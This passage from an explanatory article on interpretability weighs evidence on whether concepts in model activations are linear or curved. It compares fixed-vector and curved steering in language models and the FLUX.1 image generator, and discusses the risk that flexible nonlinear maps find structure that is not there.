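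The curved method wins ten of the 16 comparisons, loses five and ties one. Raval and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which fits the multiple-choice behaviours (seven wins out of eight) but not the tones. For rudeness in Llama, the fixed vector is more than three times as effective as the curved method.

The largest gains also call for caution. In Phi, the fixed vector moved each of the four behaviours by less than three points, although fixed vectors for tone worked very well in the same model. The behaviours may need a curve there, or the fixed vectors may have been too short. The two methods measure steering strength in different spaces, so the same setting can produce pushes of different sizes.

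Raval and colleagues also grouped the activations for one behaviour into clusters and found that each cluster had its own best direction, often far from the overall one. This helps explain why a position-dependent method can work better, but it doesn't prove curvature, because separate clusters in a flat space could also need different directions.

The paper's clearest evidence about curvature comes from artificial data. Two classes were placed on a sphere, and its curvature was varied. The methods performed about equally on gentle curves, but the fixed vector did much worse on sharp ones. This experiment shows how the methods would perform if a concept were strongly curved, but it doesn't measure how curved power-seeking is.

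Steering with a fixed vector takes one vector addition per token. The kernel method has to compare each new activation with the stored training activations, and the researchers generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per concept to fit it. For many purposes, a fixed vector with a well-chosen strength will be the sensible choice even if the concept's representation is curved.

### Curves in an image generator

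Images allow a more direct test of what lies between two endpoints, because one can prompt a model for the intermediate states and look at them. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) used FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. For each concept they wrote five ordered descriptions, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily for hair. They generated all five images from the same random noise so that little else varied.

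The activations for the three middle descriptions lay well away from the straight line between the ends. On a scale where 0 means along the line and 1 means at a right angle to it, they always scored above 0.4 and usually above 0.7.

The researchers then trained a small network to place each activation x at a position z on a one-dimensional curve γ. To steer by an amount α, their method adds

γ(z + α) − γ(z).

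The vector therefore depends on where the image already is. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the expression reduces to αw, the ordinary fixed vector. Linear steering is a special case of the method, so the comparison tests whether letting the curve bend helps.

Steering along the curve helped in all three configurations of FLUX.1. With one generation step, a score for how well the image changed in the intended direction rose from 0.108 to 0.170. FID, which measures how far the steered images as a group are from images the model generates from prompts, fell from 47.9 to 28.6 (lower is better). With the fixed direction, hair stayed straight and then suddenly curled, whereas along the curve it became wavy first. The sudden change with the fixed direction resembles what happened between unrelated prompts in language models.

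The bend is less dramatic than the images. On hair curliness, where the fitted curve bent the most, a straight line still accounted for 75% of the curve's variation. In activation space, with one generation step, the curve left 47% of the model's own changes unexplained, and the best line left 62%. With four steps, the curve left 45% unexplained and the line 49%. The nonlinear share also shrank over shorter stretches of the curve, which is why Butt and colleagues describe linearity as "a local approximation".

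This evidence bears more directly on midpoints than Raval and colleagues' results, but the curve had an advantage because its training data included the middle descriptions, and a single direction cannot pass through all of them. In a stricter test, the researchers fitted both methods to the first three descriptions and steered towards all five. The curve still did better, with direction scores of 0.110 against 0.050 and an FID of 61.7 against 89.1. That is evidence against mere memorisation, but it tests steering beyond the end of the fitted curve. Testing the middle would have meant withholding "wavy" and checking whether it appeared halfway.

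### Can a flexible method find a curve anywhere?

Nonlinear methods can fit more than linear ones, including structure that isn't there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines the extreme case of this problem. Researchers often claim that a network implements some algorithm because they can find a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. They test the map by replacing the part of an activation that supposedly holds one variable with the same part from another input. The map passes if the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

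Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions some map will align any network with any algorithm. They also found such maps in practice, for the task of working out which of two people a sentence will mention next. Their maps passed the test 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Requiring the map to be linear prevents this, but it builds in the assumption people want to test.

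A smooth curve through a handful of averages is far less flexible than an arbitrary invertible function, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the theorem's lesson about evidence still applies. A curve drawn through seven weekday averages fits them by construction, so the fit alone is not evidence for the curve.

One reply is to penalise bends and check the fit on new data, as Modell did with works he had held back, because overfitting would lower the score there. Steering along his curve also raised the probability of the target years, although he compared this with unsteered runs and not with a straight path. Raval and colleagues limited their method to low-degree polynomials. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps they needed became simpler as training progressed, which suggests another check. Running the same curve-fitting method on an untrained network would show how much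 of its success comes from what the model has learned.

Linear probes can also be too flexible. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, including a random one, so testing on held-out data matters as much for linear fits as for curved ones. Modell warns that his own method may need tens of thousands of examples for large models.

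Another objection is that researchers usually have to supply the order of the concept themselves. Butt and colleagues penalise curves that put "curly" before "wavy", and Modell's method requires the release year of every work. Modell and colleagues also have to start with a guess about how distances in the concept behave, which they then test. They admit that they often have to remove false links from the neighbour graph by hand, and that a reasonable guess may not exist for something like emotions. The best reply is their result for years, where the neighbour graph recovered the calendar order without using it. This shows that the order was in the activations, although the researchers still knew what order to look for.

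The clearest curves also belong to concepts with an obvious scale, such as weekdays, years, ages and hair. Some of these sets are fairly large, as Modell's data covers 70 years of releases and he found a similar surface for 17,381 places in the United States. But characters don't have coordinates as places do, so the study of 2,000 personas had to build its own measure of distance.

### What would count against addition

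The additive version makes a prediction that doesn't depend on whether the path is straight or curved. Modell writes it as

x = φ(z) + η,

where φ(z) is the point on the curve for the value z, and η is everything else in the activation. Changing the rest of the text should move the whole curve without changing its shape. If the weekday circle stretched or twisted from one kind of sentence to another, the features would not simply add.

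The web passages that ended in a weekday provide some evidence for addition, because the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. The clearest counterexample that Lee and colleagues list comes from the GRU, an older type of network, which encodes a token's position in concentric layers, with the length of the vector indicating the position. Scaling the vector changes the position instead of the intensity, so this encoding, unlike the weekday circles, breaks Olah's second property.

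Practical steering depends heavily on the additive version of the hypothesis. A researcher measures a difference vector on one set of texts and adds it to the activations from another, which works only if the vector means roughly the same thing regardless of the rest of the activation. If the path between two representations is curved, the researcher can fit a curve to it, but if its shape changed with every prompt, they would have to fit a new curve each time.
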